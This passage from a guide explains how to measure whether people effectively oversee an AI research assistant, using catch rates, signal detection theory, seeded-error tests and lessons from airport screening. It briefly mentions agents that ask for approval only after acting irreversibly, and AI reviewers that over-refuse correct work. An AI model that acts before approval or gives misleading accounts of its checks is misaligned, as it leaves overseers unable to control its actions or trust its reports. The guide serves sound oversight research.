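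| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Acceptable requests refused | 20 of 990 | 29 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 10% |
| Wrong-refusal rate | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Correct decisions | 98.0% | 96.2% |

Both reviewers approve 970 requests. The share of correct decisions is also misleading, because someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 99% of the time and outscore the careful reviewer. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, the organization has to know which requests were dangerous. It usually doesn't know this in ordinary work, but it can plant errors of its own.

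### What to measure

The catch rate and the wrong-refusal rate describe a reviewer's decisions. Three more measures describe what happens after an error appears:

- **Time to intervention** runs from the moment the error becomes visible to the moment someone stops or corrects it.
- **Quality of the correction** is how much of the error the person's response fixes, and whether it causes new ones.
- **Remaining harm** is the damage that the correction does not undo.

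Suppose the clinic's assistant starts emailing 2,000 patients about a follow-up study, at 100 emails a minute, and gives the wrong date. The researcher notices and stops it after five minutes, when 500 emails have gone out. A second message corrects the date for 450 of those patients. The researcher caught the error, but 50 patients still have the wrong date.

The average time to intervention can be misleading if it covers only the errors that people caught. Someone who catches one error in ten seconds and misses nine will appear faster than someone who catches all ten but takes a minute on each.

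Zhu and Cai recommend measuring most of these things, along with mental workload, instead of just confirming that a product has an approval button. They also point out that an agent that asks only after doing something irreversible is notifying the user, who has no control. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people were often highly confident when they missed silent errors, so reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for any of these measures.

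### Sensitivity and bias

A reviewer can raise their catch rate simply by refusing more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates this from real skill. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well someone distinguishes bad work from good. Bias, written *c*, is how readily they refuse. The formulas are:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(wrong-refusal rate)

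*c* = −[*z*(catch rate) + *z*(wrong-refusal rate)] / 2

Here *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. A *d′* of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell good work from bad. A negative *c* means they lean toward refusing, and a positive *c* toward approving.

The percentages in the first two rows below come from a face-memory example in OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science. The third row is the reverse of the second.

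| Reviewer | Catch rate | Wrong-refusal rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Suspicious | 98% | 50% | 2.1 | −1.0 |
| Trusting | 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 1.0 |

These reviewers are about equally good at recognizing bad work. Given the 1,000 requests above, the suspicious one would probably catch all 10 dangerous requests but refuse 495 acceptable ones. The trusting one would miss five dangerous requests and refuse about 20 acceptable ones. Which is better depends on what each kind of mistake costs. The careful and careless reviewers, by contrast, differ greatly in skill, with *d′* values of about 3.7 and 0.6. (A catch rate of 100% has no *z* value, so the calculation uses the standard correction of counting 9.5 catches out of 10.)

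A warning to be more careful may only make people refuse more often, without helping them recognize errors. Clearer evidence or better training could help them do that.

Bias also changes with how common errors are. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who see targets in 2% of images are less likely to report one than people who see them in 50%, so they find a smaller share of the real targets and raise fewer false alarms. This supports the earlier suggestion that approval studies full of bad requests make people look more vigilant than they would be at work.

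Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study how people oversee AI. They apply it to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and note that testers must first choose a standard of fairness. A laboratory has the same problem with disputed methods. If its members disagree about whether to exclude outliers, it cannot mark a reviewer right or wrong for accepting the exclusion. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection but considers intervention a separate process, so a high *d′* (a measure of how well someone tells errors from correct outputs) doesn't show that the person will stop a run in time.

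The same two measures apply to automatic reviewers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The evidence of the mistake was always visible, and the models together caught over 99% of the planted errors. But some models rejected correct recommendations more often when these came with a longer account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work. In the worst case, wrong rejections rose from 58% to 96%, though that model would have scored almost perfectly on a test containing only errors.

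### Running a seeded-error test

A seeded error is a fault that someone deliberately adds to a piece of work to see whether reviewers find it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test of peer review in which 203 reviewers caught only about a third of the ten major errors seeded in a paper. More than two-thirds of the reviewers missed that the paper's conclusions did not follow from its results.

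Suppose a laboratory's reviewers check 1,200 pieces of an assistant's work over several months, such as tables, code changes and citations. The laboratory seeds errors in 40 of them. It could run the test as follows:

1. **Choose errors typical of the field.** The best source is mistakes the laboratory has already found, such as dropped records or one fly standing in for a group. The set should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers, and the seven that no AI system caught were all pieces of deleted information. It should also range from subtle to obvious. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

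2. **Hide them among normal work.** Seeded items should look like the rest and be rare, or reviewers will become unusually alert. The laboratory also needs a sample of sound work to measure wrong refusals. An independent check of that sample is worthwhile, because a reviewer who objects to an unseeded item may have found a real error. In the audit experiment by Queen and colleagues, 19 of the 33 problems reported by reviewers with an audit agent matched no inserted error.

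3. **Keep reviewers blind to what is being measured.** They can know that tests happen, but not when, how often or with which errors. They should also have only their usual amount of time. *Counting the Bandages* shows why, using an AI model that checked drafts against financial statements. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that the model checked more when told that errors were more common. It caught none of the seeded errors without looking anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

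4. **Test late in long sessions as well as early.** Attention may fade, so a test that covers only the first half-hour can flatter the design. The laboratory should assign errors to early and late positions at random and compare the same people at both times. Otherwise, harder errors or the departure of careful reviewers could look like fatigue.

5. **Follow each catch to the end.** Someone should record when the reviewer noticed the error, what they did and whether the faulty result still reached the report.

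6. **Give the same items to an automatic reviewer.** The laboratory can then compare people alone, the automatic reviewer alone and the two together.

Suppose people catch 6 of the 40 errors and the automatic reviewer catches 24. Together they could catch from 24, if the reviewer found all six that people caught, to 30, if it found none of those six. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people added only six catches to the automatic reviewer's total. Litvak's AI systems overlapped less in the errors they caught. The best one caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all of them together caught 93.

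Combining reviewers also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. If people wrongly refuse 3% of acceptable work and the automatic reviewer wrongly refuses 5%, a system that lets either one block an item will wrongly refuse between 5% and 8% of acceptable work. The laboratory should also test the two together, as they would be used in practice, in case the automatic verdict makes people less careful.

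People may be most useful on questions that need context. In a study of 72 student research projects described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, AI agents reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation. It is therefore worth comparing results for each kind of error as well as overall.

### How much a small test can show

Reviewers who catch 6 of 40 errors have a catch rate of 15%, but luck has a large effect on a sample this small. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 29%. The laboratory can conclude that its reviewers miss most errors of this kind, but it can't tell whether they catch one in 14 or more than one in four. If they caught 60 of 400 errors, also 15%, the interval would shrink to about 12% to 19%.

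Comparing two designs is harder. If reviewers catch 12 of 40 errors after the laboratory introduces a new display, the catch rate has doubled from 15% to 30%. But the 95% interval for the change runs from about 3 percentage points worse to 32 points better, so the display might not have helped.

The careful reviewer who refused all 10 dangerous requests might still have a true catch rate as low as 72%.

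These intervals assume that each error is an independent trial. If four reviewers see ten errors each, one unusually careless person can lower the overall detection rate, so the real uncertainty is greater.

### What airports have learned

Airports have used seeded errors for at least two decades, in a practice called threat image projection. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the fake item disappears and the screener must examine the bag again. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) also describe a message that appears when a screener misses a fake item.

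Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more fake items also tended to find more real ones, so the scores measure something useful. But screeners found a larger share of the fake items than of the real ones.

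One likely reason is that some fake items are too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images and judged about a third unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. A laboratory's seeded errors could also be too easy, so its catch rate is probably best read as an upper estimate.

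Scores at the airport rose over the four years, until many screeners scored close to the maximum and the test no longer distinguished well between them. The screeners may have become more skilled, or learned to recognize the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images as average scores approach 90%. A laboratory that keeps testing people by dropping rows from data may similarly teach them to count rows and check nothing else.

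Judging how well one person catches errors takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Experts recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person tested, and reaching that level took an average of 214 fake items per screener. If a laboratory seeded errors in 3% of its work, each person would have to review over 7,000 items to encounter 214 seeded errors. A laboratory should therefore use the test to judge its review process, not to rank its staff.

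Airports also limit how long screeners review images. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research center, quotes an EU rule that cabin-baggage screeners should normally do this for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then stop for at least ten. The center describes the limit as debated, and nobody has established an equivalent for reviewing an AI assistant's work.

### Side effects and ethics

Planting errors can change the behavior it is meant to measure. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had young adults, not radiologists, search for simulated tumors, and tested whether adding images with targets would help them find rare targets. The added images raised the share containing a target from 4% to 44%. People then found more of the original targets but also gave more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in their ability to tell images with targets from images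 without them.

More encouragingly, Chen and Howe cite two studies, one on cervical-cancer screening and one on baggage screeners, in which short bursts of frequent targets also improved sensitivity. Even without that improvement, making reviewers more suspicious might help if a false alarm requires only a quick rerun in the laboratory. But a catch rate measured while many errors are being planted would not represent the rate in ordinary weeks.

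The greater danger in research is that a seeded error spreads beyond the test. An airport can remove a fake gun from the screen at once, but a false number may already be in a draft, a slide or another agent's notes. The laboratory should seed errors only in copies, and someone outside the review should keep a list of the errors. Software should block the release of any work that contains a listed error. After removing an error, the laboratory should rerun the analysis and have someone review it again, as a screener re-examines the bag once the fake gun is gone. It should never seed errors in work that could affect a patient's care before someone removes the errors.

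Seeding also involves deceiving colleagues. Chen and Howe told their participants about the extra images because they did not think they could deceive professional radiologists in a clinic. A laboratory can likewise get its members' agreement in advance, explain who will see the results and promise not to use them for discipline. It may also need ethics approval if it intends to publish. Where these precautions are impractical, people can review old analyses with errors added. This is safer but less realistic, since they know nothing depends on the outcome.

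### Signs that oversight has become nominal

The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), distinguishes symbolic oversight from effective oversight, in which a person's involvement tangibly improves outcomes. A high approval rate can occur under either, but the signs below can be reasons to look more closely. The suggested changes follow from the evidence in this and earlier sections, though few have been tested directly with AI research assistants.

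| Sign | What to change |
|---|---|
| People approve requests faster than they could read them | Remove low-risk requests and show the consequences of the rest |
| The catch rate falls late in a session | Shorten sessions or hand the work to someone fresh |
| Wrong refusals rise along with catches | Provide clearer evidence instead of more warnings |
| Reviewers cannot name anything that would make them refuse | Agree on specific risks before the review starts |
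| Reviewers report problems, but results go out unchanged | Give a named person the power to delay release |
| Requests arrive after the action | Move the approval gate earlier or make the action reversible |
| People catch only what the automatic reviewer catches | Have them check interpretation and local knowledge instead |
| Nobody knows the catch rate | Run a seeded-error test |

These changes may not work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds that common remedies, such as training overseers or showing them an AI's confidence scores, have had inconsistent effects. After making a change, the laboratory should repeat the test with new errors of similar difficulty, since reviewers may remember the old ones.
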